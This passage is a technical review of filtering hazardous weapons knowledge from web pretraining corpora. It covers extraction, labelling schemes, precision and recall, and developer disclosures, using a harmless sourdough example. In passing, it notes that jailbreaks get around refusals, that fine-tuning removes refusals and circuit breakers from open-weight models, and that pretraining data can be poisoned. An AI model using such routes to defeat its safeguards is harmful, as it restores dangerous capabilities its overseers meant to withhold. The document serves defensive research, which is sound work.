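# Filtering hazardous content from web pretraining corpora: classifiers, summaries and page noise

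## What a web corpus is and what a hazard filter does

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a developer adjusts the model to predict each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. That text is the pretraining corpus. Most of it comes from the web, and a small part of the web explains dangerous things, such as how to make a chemical or biological weapon. Hazard filtering is the attempt to find and remove that material before pretraining starts, so that the model is not trained on it.

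The filter is one stage in the process that turns web pages into training text, and it can only work on what the earlier stages leave.

### One page's route into the corpus

A harmless stand-in makes the process easier to follow. Suppose a developer wants a model that knows nothing about keeping a sourdough starter alive, and suppose a home-baking site has an article on exactly that. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, stores the page as HTML, the code from which a browser draws it. The words in that code include a good deal besides the article:

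| Part of the page | Example text | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie notice | We use cookies to improve your visit | Page noise |
| Menu | Home, Breads, Cakes, Garden, Shop | Page noise |
| Headline and article | Feeding a rye starter, then 600 words of advice | Main content |
| Advertisement halfway down | Stand mixers, 20% off this week | Page noise |
| Counters and buttons | 14 likes, Share, Print | Page noise |
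| Related links | Five sourdough starters compared | Page noise |
| Footer | Privacy, Contact, Terms of use | Page noise |

Main content is the part of a page that its author wrote for readers, and everything else is page noise. The difference matters to a hazard filter because a page about pruning roses may mention sourdough starters in its related links but contain no information about them. Conversely, a travel diary with a headline about Lisbon may include a paragraph with a complete method for reviving a starter.

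Next, a program extracts plain text from the HTML and tries to leave out the noise. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) described this step and the later ones for a corpus they built from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. Common Crawl also supplies extracted text, but they found navigation menus and advertising in it, so they used the raw HTML instead. Their own extraction still left stray lines in many documents, such as navigation buttons and like counters. They wrote a filter to delete those lines and discarded any page that lost more than 5% of its text to it.

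Their pipeline removed most pages for reasons unrelated to noise or hazards. A language classifier discarded pages in languages other than English, which left 48% of the original documents. Simple quality rules then removed pages with heavy repetition, odd lengths or too many symbols, which left 23%. Deduplication, the removal of exact and near copies, roughly halved the remaining text. The sourdough article would probably pass these steps because it is connected English prose. If forty other sites had copied it, one or a few copies would remain.

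Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same process at a larger scale. Reflection AI, which developed the language model Beam, began with 245 billion raw HTML pages and had 97 billion documents after deleting exact copies. Exact matching compares whole texts, so it misses a copy of an article that contains a different advertisement, and a second search is needed to find such near copies. That search, followed by quality rules and trained quality classifiers, reduced the corpus, excluding its non-English part, from 111 trillion tokens to 9.7 trillion. A token is a word or word fragment that a model processes as one unit.

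A hazard filter that examines wording has to run after extraction, and it takes less compute after deduplication and quality filtering, when under a tenth of the text is left. Those earlier steps are not a substitute for it, because a clear, accurate laboratory manual is high-quality text whatever it explains. Reflection AI deliberately tested its quality classifier on well-written documents about taboo subjects. Quality filtering can even make a missed hazardous passage matter more. Reflection AI found that a standard set of quality rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in its web collections on mathematics, code and science, so it used gentler rules for those collections. It then trained on its science and engineering text, much of which came from scanned PDFs, an average of 2.1 times, so a hazardous passage that slipped into that portion would have reached the model about twice.

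After the last filter, a program splits the surviving text into tokens and packs them into sequences of fixed length (16,384 tokens for Beam). The page no longer has an address, layout or title, so it can be found only by its text, among trillions of other tokens.

### What the filter looks for, and how to score it

A hazardous passage is text containing the knowledge the filter is meant to remove, whatever the rest of the page is about. The hard cases involve dual-use knowledge, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, much of what a vaccine researcher needs to know about a virus would also help someone who wanted to spread it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe the goal as reducing unwanted capabilities without harming wanted ones, and give biology research as something a model should still be able to help with.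 A filter that removed all of biology would reduce the unwanted capabilities but harm the wanted ones.

Most filters give each page a score and remove the page if the score passes a threshold. Four things can then happen. Suppose people have checked 10,000 pages by hand and found sourdough passages on 100 of them, and the filter flags 150 pages:

| | Page holds a hazardous passage | Page holds none |
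|---|---|---|
| Filter flags the page | 80 (true positives) | 70 (false positives) |
| Filter lets it through | 20 (false negatives) | 9,830 (true negatives) |

*Recall* is the share of hazardous pages that the filter flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of flagged pages that are hazardous, here 80 of 150, or 53%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless pages that the filter flags, here 70 of 9,900, or 0.7%. The *base rate* is the share of all pages that are hazardous, which is 1% in this sample. People easily confuse precision with the false positive rate. Almost half of the flagged pages here are harmless, even though the filter flags only 0.7% of harmless pages, because harmless pages are so much more common than hazardous ones.

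Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Researchers often combine the two in a single number, *F1*, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here it is 0.64. F1 gives equal weight to a missed hazard and a wrongly removed page, which a developer worried about weapons may not want. Losing seventy pages about roses matters little if the corpus has billions of pages.

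Reflection AI reports these measures for a filter that catches text-recognition errors rather than hazardous content, specifically scanned pages where the software got stuck repeating text. The filter has a precision of 89.5% and a recall of 92.0%, giving an F1 of about 0.91, and its false positive rate on clean pages is 0.06%. Reflection AI also reports a recall of 99.3% for severe cases. A separate figure for severe cases would also be useful for hazard filters, since missing a complete procedure is worse than missing a passing mention.

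### Why filter before training

Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or use unlearning methods to try to erase knowledge from a finished model. Both approaches start from a model that has already learned the material. Users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around refusals, and if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can train the refusals away. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that never learned the material holds up better. Their filtered models scored close to chance on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of proxy knowledge, meaning publishable facts that are closely related to a hazard. After further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, the models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. EleutherAI, the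 research group that led the work, contrasts this with circuit breaking, a fix applied after the model has learned the material, which disrupts its processing when the hazardous subject comes up. A little further training on hazardous papers undid circuit breaking, as did further training on ordinary Wikipedia text.

When the researchers put the abstract of a relevant paper into the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it nearly as well as the unfiltered one, so a model with a search tool may be able to look up what its training left out. EleutherAI therefore recommends combining filtering with other defences. It leaves a comparison with unlearning algorithms to future work, so the case for filtering over unlearning rests more on the argument about weights and the failure of circuit breaking than on a direct comparison. A developer can revise refusal training in a finished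 model, but cleanly fixing a gap in the filter found after pretraining means pretraining again, which is expensive.

### From obscenity lists to weapons knowledge

The first widely used harm filters for web corpora targeted obscenity. C4, a corpus from 2020, excludes text that contains any word on a list of rude terms. Filtering with such a list takes almost no compute, but it cannot distinguish a pornographic page from a medical one. Penedo and colleagues noted that word rules like C4's easily block medical and legal pages, and they filtered by URL instead, using a list of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in the URL. The address lists in common use also wrongly included popular blogging platforms and pop culture sites.

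Toxicity classifiers, which are trained on labelled examples to recognise abusive language, came next. The builders of The Pile and Dolma both used one. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran several of the older filters over samples of Common Crawl and counted how many sentences naming people each one removed. C4's word list removed 4.2% of the sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. Dolma's classifier removed far fewer, 0.9% and 0.3%, but the gap between the groups was proportionally wider.

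Filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) knowledge have a harder target than toxicity filters, because abuse tends to show in the wording, while a dangerous procedure can use the same vocabulary as a textbook. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite earlier work in which removing toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity, which is an unwelcome side effect for a toxicity filter. A CBRN filter, by contrast, is meant to leave the model without an understanding of the subject.

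Two detailed public tests of such filters appeared in August 2025, *Deep Ignorance* and *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The second used a classifier to remove harmful CBRN text from pretraining data at Anthropic, then trained models from scratch on the rest. Filtering cut the models' margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by a third and preserved their useful abilities. Rathi and Radford followed in January 2026 with filters that work on single tokens.

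### What developers disclose

Published research of this kind contains little information about what companies do with their main models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that descriptions of filtering were becoming vaguer. They list ten models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and an early Claude, whose reports mention no filtering for harm. EleutherAI observed in 2025 that some companies said they filtered data for safety, but that none described the method, the amount removed or the effect on the model.

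The 2026 documents from OpenAI and Anthropic do not fill those gaps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering training data, and it names only personal information as a target. In the earlier GPT-5 card, OpenAI gave more detail, naming its Moderation API, a content-checking service, and a set of safety classifiers that help keep out harmful or sensitive material, including sexual content involving minors. A privacy document from OpenAI (2025) adds that the company excludes sites known for spam, illegal content or harmful material, so the older method of filtering by address list is still in use.

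The EU's AI Act now makes developers disclose a little more. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the Act, confirms that the company used text from Common Crawl and applied "safety filtering" to public datasets. It says the company's measures against illegal content may include keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. The summary does not mention CBRN knowledge. Much of that knowledge is legal to publish, so a section on illegal content would not have to cover it.

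Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "deduplication and classification" among the company's data-cleaning methods but does not specify there what the classifiers look for. In the card, Anthropic also judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and it relies on safeguards around the model to block such use. Outside readers cannot tell from this whether Anthropic ran a CBRN filter like the one its researchers tested in 2025, but if it did, the filter left considerable capability in place.

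Meta counts filtering training data as the first stage of its protections. The evidence in the chemical and biological mitigations section of its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) is about refusals, with a refusal rate of 98.0% on one set of hazardous biology prompts. Meta writes that it does not outline its full set of mitigations there. A refusal rate measures how the finished product behaves, so it cannot show how much hazardous knowledge the model has.

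Reflection AI is the most open of the four about what it has not yet done. For Beam, it removed duplicates to limit memorisation, removed or redacted personal data, and filtered out sexual content. It says future data filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms. Beam's weights are public, and filtering is most useful for open-weight models, whose refusals are the easiest to train away. Reflection AI nonetheless rates the added biological and chemical risk as limited, partly because comparable open models already exist. Its report gives no precision, recall or removal rate for safety filtering, although it gives all three error measures for the filter that catches badly scanned pages.

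## Deciding what counts as hazardous and labelling example pages

Developers train a hazard filter on example pages that people or language models have labelled, and usually measure its recall and precision on more pages labelled the same way. Those measurements therefore don't reveal mistakes in the definition of a hazard. If the labellers mark every page that mentions sourdough as hazardous, a filter that deletes exactly those pages gets a perfect score, even though many of them teach readers nothing.

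### Three questions about one page

A label can record what a page is about, whether it promotes or enables harm, or how severe the harm is. Suppose the developer who wants a model that cannot keep a sourdough starter alive has four pages to label. One is a safety data sheet, in which a supplier lists a product's hazards and explains how to store and handle it.

| Page | What is it about? | Does it promote keeping a starter? | Does it enable it? | How severe is it? |
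|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report: a bakery's century-old starter dies in a power cut | Sourdough | No | No | Passing mention |
| Safety data sheet for a dried starter culture | Product safety | No | Barely: a storage temperature | One usable detail |
| Textbook chapter on fermentation | Microbiology | No | In part: why regular feeding works | Principles without a method |
| How-to guide: feeding steps with weights and times | Sourdough | No, it only lists the steps | Yes | Complete method |

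A filter for the topic of sourdough would remove the news report, which teaches nothing, and keep the textbook chapter. Asking whether a page promotes sourdough doesn't help, because none of the four pages urges anyone to keep a starter. A laboratory protocol, like the how-to guide, can enable an activity without encouraging it, so a guideline for a weapons filter has to treat promoting harm and enabling harm as separate questions.

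*WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark of language models' answers to people's questions, has a usable test for whether an answer enables harm. An answer fails if a harmful actor is "measurably closer to their goal" after reading it. Partial recipes fail, and so do complete ones with a perfunctory warning. An answer passes if it stays conceptual and leaves the reader to supply all the key steps. The test suits single answers better than web pages, because a model is pretrained on the entire corpus. Two pages that each contain half a method might both pass, even though the model would be trained on the whole method.

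### Labelling subjects across billions of pages

Topic labels are the easiest to produce in bulk. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) presents a corpus of 23.6 billion web pages, each labelled in 12 categories. The team at Essential AI took its subject codes from a public-domain counterpart of the Dewey system, which libraries use to arrange books. Each extra digit narrows the subject, so 5 is science, 51 is mathematics and 512 is algebra. Other categories cover the type of document (a news article, a tutorial, a product page), the education it assumes and its technical correctness. One category covers extraction faults and includes a label for menus, headers and sidebars left in the text.

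Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, labelled 104.6 million pages. Running it on the rest would have taken too much computing, so researchers trained a model about a sixtieth of the size to imitate its labels, a technique called distillation. The small model is 50 times faster, but still took about a week on 512 processors to label the corpus. Its labels are nearly as good as the large model's in most categories, but not for extraction faults, such as leftover menus. On a random sample, the large model agreed with two reference models on 93% of pages in that category, and the small one on 79%. The small model's labels for these faults are therefore a weak guide to page noise.

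To test the subject codes, the team hand-picked 42 web addresses for mathematics and 30 for programming, most of them whole sites or large sections of sites, and measured how many of their pages each filter found. The team also trained simple fastText classifiers, which work from words and short word sequences, for comparison.

| Subject | Filter | Vetted pages found | Share of corpus kept |
|---|---|---|---|
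| Mathematics | Subject code | 98.0% | 0.5% |
| Mathematics | fastText, higher threshold | 74.6% | 3.8% |
| Mathematics | fastText, lower threshold | 98.5% | 47.9% |
| Programming | Subject codes | 96.5% | 7.5% |
| Programming | Subject codes and document type | 94.9% | 4.8% |
| Programming | fastText | 25.2% | 6.4% |

The large model assigned these labels. On a fresh sample, the small model found 97.6% of the mathematics pages and 97.1% of the programming pages.

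### Why a hazard is harder to find than a subject

The test that produced the 98% recall was easier than hazard filtering. The team chose only addresses where at least 90% of the material was on the subject, then counted every page there as a page to find. The test therefore left out stray passages, such as a paragraph of algebra on a gardening site. A hazard filter has to find such passages, and there is no equivalent list of dedicated sites from which to measure its recall.

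The test also did not measure precision. The mathematics filter kept roughly 520,000 pages, of which about 16,000 came from the vetted sites, and the recall figure does not show how many of the other pages were mathematics.

A filter based on subject codes could miss many relevant pages. Hojel and colleagues labelled FineMath, a dataset that other researchers built by searching the web for pages that teach mathematical reasoning. Only 61.9% of its pages received the code for mathematics, 51, as a first or second choice. Many of the others were physics or economics. A developer who removed everything under code 51 to keep a model from learning mathematics would leave more than a third of FineMath in place.

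A hazard is also a narrower category than a subject, and labellers agree less on narrow categories. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the share of items on which two labellers agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Between the large model and the two reference models, it was 0.88 for the first digit of the subject code, 0.81 for two digits and 0.64 for three. Even if assigned perfectly, three-digit codes would not separate a vaccine study from a method for making a virus more dangerous.

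### Adding the form of the page

Knowing a page's document type helps a little in judging what a reader could do with it. Essential-Web's list of document types comes from WebOrganizer, a scheme introduced in *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025). WebOrganizer gives each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as academic writing, tutorial or Q&A forum. The two sets of labels are nearly independent. Their normalised mutual information is about 0.10, on a scale where 0 means one label gives no information about the other and 1 means they duplicate each other. Format therefore adds information that topic lacks, and a tutorial on a dangerous subject deserves a closer look than a news article on it. Format is only a clue, since academic papers and forum posts can also contain complete methods.

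When Wettig and colleagues sorted pages into 24 clusters by text similarity, the clusters overlapped with the topics (0.46 on the same measure) far more than with the formats (0.13), so clustering alone would not have produced the format labels. A developer who picks examples from such clusters will get a good spread of subjects but may get few how-to guides.

The team's way of writing definitions is worth copying. It drafted categories from existing web directories, had the language model Llama-3.1-405B label sample pages, read the results and revised the wording. It then trained a 140-million-parameter classifier on the labels. When the model could not reliably tell comment sections from discussion forums, the team merged the two categories. Merging will not always work for a hazard guideline, because the filter needs the distinction between "explains the principle" and "gives the method".

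If each page gets only one topic, the label leaves out any passage on another subject. The Lisbon travel diary that contains a method for reviving a starter would be labelled as travel. Essential-Web allows a second subject, but this helps only if the labeller judges the passage important enough to mention.

A more recent pipeline labels subject and safety separately. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o label 500,000 documents by theme (26 broad themes, 105 finer categories) and score them on nine qualities, including safety. They distilled both sets of labels into one small model with separate outputs. A developer can then see which subjects lose the most pages at a given safety threshold, which would not be visible with a single "hazardous biology" label.

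### Labelling intent: Safe, Topical and Toxic

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025) aims to separate pages that discuss harm from pages that promote it. It labels each page Safe, Topical or Toxic for each of five harms: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. Safe pages have nothing to do with the harm. Topical pages discuss it neutrally or helpfully, like a history of riots or a clinical guideline on eating disorders. Toxic pages promote it or explain how to do it, like a detailed guide to financial fraud.

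Harmful pages are rare, so to collect enough of them, the Microsoft researchers first ran GPT-4o on 1 million random pages from Common Crawl. They used a deliberately broad prompt, meant to catch any page with even a remote connection to one of the harms, which left about 50,000 pages. In an earlier trial the prompt had caught every page it should have, but the researchers had found the roughly 200 pages in that trial by searching for the harms by name. Such pages tend to be about the harm throughout, so the trial is weak evidence that the prompt would catch a long page with one harmful paragraph.

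The researchers drew a sample spread across topics from the 50,000 pages and added some unrelated pages, for a total of 491. Two in-house experts, each with more than five years' experience with hazardous content, labelled every page independently. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is read much like kappa. They discussed the pages they disagreed on and clarified the guidelines.

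The researchers then wrote a narrower prompt for GPT-4o, the Topical and Toxic Prompt (TTP), with worked examples and an instruction to reason before answering. Its results on Toxic pages were:

| Harm | Toxic pages in the set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 43 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Ideological harm | 50 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Sexual content | 41 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Illegal activities | 21 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
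| Self-inflicted harm | 12 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Toxic overall | | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The overall scores are higher than those in most rows, probably because a page flagged under the wrong harm still counts as a Toxic page found. Some rows are based on very few pages. Self-inflicted harm has only 12 Toxic pages, so one more miss would lower its recall by eight points. Mendu and colleagues describe refining the prompt to do better on this evaluation set, so the scores may be somewhat inflated. The recall of 0.79 also doesn't account for any Toxic pages that the broad prompt had already discarded.

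They blame the weak results for hate and violence on what they call reporting pages. Such a page describes an incident without endorsing it, often quoting the hateful statement in full, so it has the wording of a Toxic page but the purpose of a Topical one. A weapons filter would face a similar problem with a news story about a foiled plot, but the story's purpose would matter less than whether it includes the method.

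The prompt also worked much worse with other models. Its F1 score was 0.83 with GPT-4o, 0.64 with Gemini 2 Flash and 0.35 with Gemma 2 27B. Anyone who changes the labelling model therefore needs to check the new model's labels against human labels again.

To get a cheaper classifier, the researchers had TTP label 3 million pages and used about 258,000 of them to train and test HarmFormer, a model with 149 million parameters. HarmFormer reads up to 1,024 tokens and labels them Safe, Topical or Toxic separately for each harm. TTP also supplied the answers for HarmFormer's test, so its precision of 0.88 and recall of 0.81 measure how well it imitates TTP, including TTP's mistakes. This makes it misleading to compare these scores with TTP's own, which are slightly lower. Most of HarmFormer's false positives were again reporting pages. On a public set of short texts that OpenAI had labelled, HarmFormer's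 precision was 0.64 and its recall 0.84.

TTP's labels also show how much text a filter would remove if it treated every page about a harmful subject as harmful. In FineWeb, a cleaned corpus made from Common Crawl, TTP labelled 3.9% of pages as Toxic and 10.6% as Topical. Removing both groups would delete up to 14.5% of the corpus, most of it news, health information and similar discussion.

However, the Topical label would keep too much dangerous technical knowledge in the corpus. The scheme has no category for weapons, and it classes academic analysis and ethical hacking tutorials as Topical, so they are kept. A sober research paper with a usable method for making a pathogen more dangerous would fit that description well. Intent is a poor basis for filtering technical methods, although it suits hate speech, where the attitude is much of the harm.

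### Labelling severity: the SafeLM scale

A severity score lets a developer treat a passing mention differently from a set of instructions. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, wrote a six-level scale for the data behind SafeLM, a small language model:

| Score | Examples of what earns it |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe |
| 1 | Mild profanity, casual mention of alcohol |
| 2 | Minor insults; mild medical or financial advice without a disclaimer |
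| 3 | Stereotypes; brief mention of weapons, self-harm or crime without detail |
| 4 | Slurs; detailed references to illegal activities; encouragement of violence |
| 5 | Hate speech and threats; promotion of or instruction in harmful acts; leaked personal data |

A page gets the highest score that any of its content earns, so ten brief mentions of weapons still score 3. The labeller also writes a short reason, such as "financial advice" or "WMD", which lets a developer tell a page of threats from a page of weapons instructions, since both score 5. A polite scientific paper that is legal to publish may score 0 because it matches none of the descriptions for higher scores, however useful it would be to an attacker.

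GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, produced the training labels by applying the scale to pages from FineWeb. Maini and colleagues report 10,000 labelled examples in their main text, but the training mixture in their appendix adds up to about 39,000. It has 30,000 pages from FineWeb, most of them harmless, and 3,000 examples each from the forum 4chan and two collections of toxic text. The researchers used this mixture to fine-tune embedding models, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, to predict one of the six scores. Because most web pages score 0, a model can do well by predicting 0 nearly every time, so the researchers gave errors on unsafe examples extra weight, a factor of 100 for the larger models.

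The researchers also had Qwen 2.5-7B, a general language model, apply the written scale, and used the higher of the two results as the final score. This finds more unsafe pages but also wrongly flags more safe ones, which language models already tended to do. One version of Llama gave 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation, and a small Qwen model gave 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for "illegal activity". The researchers accepted the extra false positives because they cared most about recall and planned to rewrite many of the flagged pages instead of discarding them. They compared their classifiers on further labels from GPT-4o-mini, which leaves the same doubt as HarmFormer's test. A later section describes an outside audit.

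### What to write down before labelling

None of these schemes can serve unchanged as the definition for a weapons filter. A developer has to write one, and labellers need it to settle the awkward pages as well as the obvious ones. For the sourdough filter it might read:

| Choice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Knowledge to remove | How to start, feed, store or revive a starter |
| Nearby knowledge to keep | Baking with commercial yeast; the general biology of fermentation |
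| Test for "enables" | The reader could carry out at least one stage without further help |
| Severity | 0 nothing, 1 mention, 2 principles or fragments, 3 a complete stage; remove at 3 |
| What to label | Each passage; the page takes its highest score |
| Page noise | Ignore menus, related links and advertising, whatever words they contain |
| Reports and quotations | Judge what the quoted text enables, not the reporter's attitude |
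| Doubtful cases | Mark as unclear, give the reason, pass to a second labeller |

The entry on nearby knowledge usually takes several drafts. Annotators for *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for removing dual-use knowledge from trained models, followed a written guideline. They accepted a concept if it had plausible good and bad uses, rejected it if it was inherently harmful or too narrow, and otherwise marked it as unclear. The researchers first revised the instructions for the model that proposed the concepts, working in rounds of 100 samples, and the annotators then reached a kappa of 0.81. Concepts that were still unclear after discussion were discarded. Discarding them is reasonable for a benchmark, but a filter has to keep or remove every page, so its test set should include the doubtful ones.

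The guideline should also say whether to remove or keep a page when discussion does not settle the case. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that a developer can train dual-use material back into a filtered model fairly efficiently. A missed hazard is harder to correct after pretraining, which favours removing pages when there is real doubt, as long as there are few of them.

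The wording of the question put to labellers changes their answers. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences, and invited them to describe the harm of keeping it and the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that older pretraining filters had flagged. Those filters target slurs, sexual vocabulary and toxicity, so the figure does not apply to weapons. But a labeller who has to consider the harm of removing a page will probably flag fewer pages than one who looks only for danger, so the guideline has to specify which judgement labellers should make.

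The students agreed on 85% of their answers, but their kappa was only 0.46. The kappa formula implies that they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance, because they answered "keep" so often. In a random sample of web pages, where hazards are much rarer, two labellers could agree on 99% of pages without agreeing on a single hazardous one. A developer should therefore report kappa as well as raw agreement, and measure kappa on a sample with plenty of hazardous and borderline pages. Ready-made positives, such as the sets of papers collected for WMDP, save labelling time but contain few borderline cases.

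Language models label documents more consistently than people do, but consistent labels can still be wrong. Hojel and colleagues had six people label 1,150 documents by subject, document type, depth of reasoning and education level. Agreement between pairs of people, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.38 to 0.54, while agreement between two language models reached 0.81. Every person agreed more with the models than with the other people. These results support using models to apply a settled definition to millions of pages. They give weaker support for letting models decide what is hazardous, because two models may misread the guideline in the same way. Experts in the hazard should therefore label the test pages without first seeing a model's answer.

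## Extracting text from web pages

People labelling pages can recognise menus and advertising at a glance and ignore them, but a program has only the HTML. HTML has tags that identify parts of a page, such as *nav* for a menu and *article* for an article, although many sites use generic containers instead. A program usually can't judge by the layout either, because archives like Common Crawl typically store pages without the stylesheets that control it, as Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dripper*. Extractors therefore have to infer which text is main content from tags, text length, links and wording.

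### How the common extractors work

The simplest option is to use WET files, the plain text that Common Crawl supplies alongside the HTML, as the builders of C4 did. These files keep most of a page's visible text, including menus and advertising, so Penedo and colleagues started from the HTML instead. The builders of another corpus, DCLM, found that replacing WET text with the output of either Trafilatura or Resiliparse, two extractors described below, raised their models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by at least 2.5 points (cited in *AICC*, Ma, Qiu et al., 2025).

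jusText, an older extractor, judges each block of text by its length, its links and its share of common words such as "the" and "of". The numbers here are the default settings in NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html_extractors.justext*, the documentation for the version in the company's data-preparation software.

1. Split the page into blocks at tags that normally start a new line, such as those for paragraphs, headings, list items and table cells.
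2. Discard any block in which links make up more than 20% of the text.
3. If a block has fewer than 70 characters, discard it if it contains a link. Otherwise mark it "short" and decide later.
4. In longer blocks, count the common words. Discard the block if they make up less than 30% of its words. Keep it if they make up at least 32% and the block has more than 200 characters. Mark anything in between "near-good".
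5. Settle the short and near-good blocks by looking at their neighbours. For example, keep a short block between two good ones and discard one between two bad ones.

The last step works because main content and page noise both tend to come in runs. The common words are a rough test for full sentences, which menus and product lists seldom contain.

According to its *Python usage* guide, Trafilatura applies its own rules first and falls back on two other extractors, jusText and Readability, if the result is too short. Its source code shows that if the text is still below a minimum length, the program usually runs a simpler extraction on the original page, before any cleaning. This can recover an article that the rules missed, but it may also bring back noise that they had removed. By default, Trafilatura keeps tables and readers' comments.

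Resiliparse is built for speed and relies mostly on tags and simple text patterns. On a small sample page in its *HTML2Text* guide, the basic settings extract the menu, the article and the copyright line in the footer. Turning on the main-content option removes the menu and footer but leaves the description of an image. The option is also meant to remove sidebars, some advertising and elements that the browser would not display. It is off by default, so a developer who forgets to turn it on gets output much closer to a WET file.

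### One page, four versions

Suppose the article on feeding a rye starter also has an equipment line, a table of feeding weights and times, and a comment from a reader. The tools' rules and default settings suggest roughly these results, with Resiliparse's main-content option on:

| Part of the page | WET file | jusText | Trafilatura | Resiliparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu and footer links | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped if tagged as such |
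| Headline and article | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Equipment line | Kept | Dropped | Kept | Kept |
| Feeding table | Kept without its layout | Dropped | Kept, but cells may be lost | Kept, but columns may merge |
| Unlinked advertisement between paragraphs | Kept | Kept | May stay | May stay |
| Related links | Kept | Dropped | Usually dropped | Dropped if tagged as a sidebar |
| Long reader comment | Kept | Usually kept | Kept | Usually kept |

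jusText makes two mistakes here. The equipment line reads "Rye flour 50 g, water 50 g, mature starter 10 g, glass jar, digital scales, thermometer". It has 87 characters and almost no common words, so jusText discards it at step 4. The advertisement, "Stand mixers, 20% off this week", has only 31 characters and no link, so jusText marks it short, then keeps it because it lies between two good paragraphs. The output therefore has the mixer offer but not the ingredients.

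In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that scraped text does not include the content of programmatic advertisements, which an advertising network inserts as the page loads. The advertising left in a corpus is therefore more likely to be text that sites write into their own pages, such as special offers and sponsored paragraphs.

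Reader comments can get through both extraction and filtering. Graf and colleagues found that Resiliparse kept 72% of test comments, and that about 7% of the extracted pages with ordinary comments then passed a standard set of filters. A hazard filter therefore has to check comments for hazardous passages, even on pages whose articles are harmless.

### The extractor helps decide which pages survive

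Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, tested how much the choice of extractor affects the finished corpus. They extracted text from the raw pages behind DCLM separately with jusText, Trafilatura and Resiliparse, then put each version through the same filters and deduplication. The last filter kept the 11% of pages that a quality classifier scored highest.

Only 39% of the surviving pages survived under more than one extractor. The other 61% would have been missing from the corpus if the developer had chosen a different extractor. For 26.7% of sites with at least 50 surviving pages, a single extractor accounted for at least 60% of those pages. This is likely because the filters run on the extracted text, so a missing paragraph or a leftover menu can push the same page above or below a cut-off.

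The researchers then combined the three sets. If several versions of a page had survived, they kept only one, preferring Resiliparse's, then Trafilatura's, then jusText's. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on the resulting data and tested them on CORE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and on MMLU.

| Extractors | Quality cut-off | Tokens | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | Top 11% | 386 billion | 47.4 | 52.9 |
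| Resiliparse | Top 18% | 650 billion | 47.1 | 47.4 |
| All three | Top 11% for each | 565 billion | 47.9 | 51.4 |
| All three | Top 11% for Resiliparse, top 15% for the others | 662 billion | 47.6 | 50.8 |

Combining the extractors at the same cut-off gave 46% more tokens than Resiliparse alone. The largest gain, 71%, also required looser cut-offs for Trafilatura and jusText. Some of the extra text was duplicated, because each extractor's output was deduplicated separately. If two sites carry the same article, this can keep a different site's copy for each extractor, and the combined corpus then contains both. Another round of deduplication removed 7–8% of the combined tokens, leaving a gain of up to 58%.

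The CORE scores are too close to rank the methods, since scores varied by about a point from chance alone in repeated runs with smaller models. The MMLU scores suggest that, for a developer who wants about 650 billion tokens, adding extractors is better than lowering the standard for text from a single extractor. Extra text helps most when raw data is scarce. In the most restricted test, a model with 1 billion parameters scored 30.8 on CORE after training on Resiliparse's text 15 times, and 33.5 after training on the larger combined corpus about nine times.

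Developers who are running out of web text have good reason to combine extractors, but the hazard filter then has more pages to check. A recall figure measured on the pages kept with one extractor doesn't cover the pages that the others add. Li and colleagues warn that better extraction may expose models to more harmful content.

### Lost tables and code

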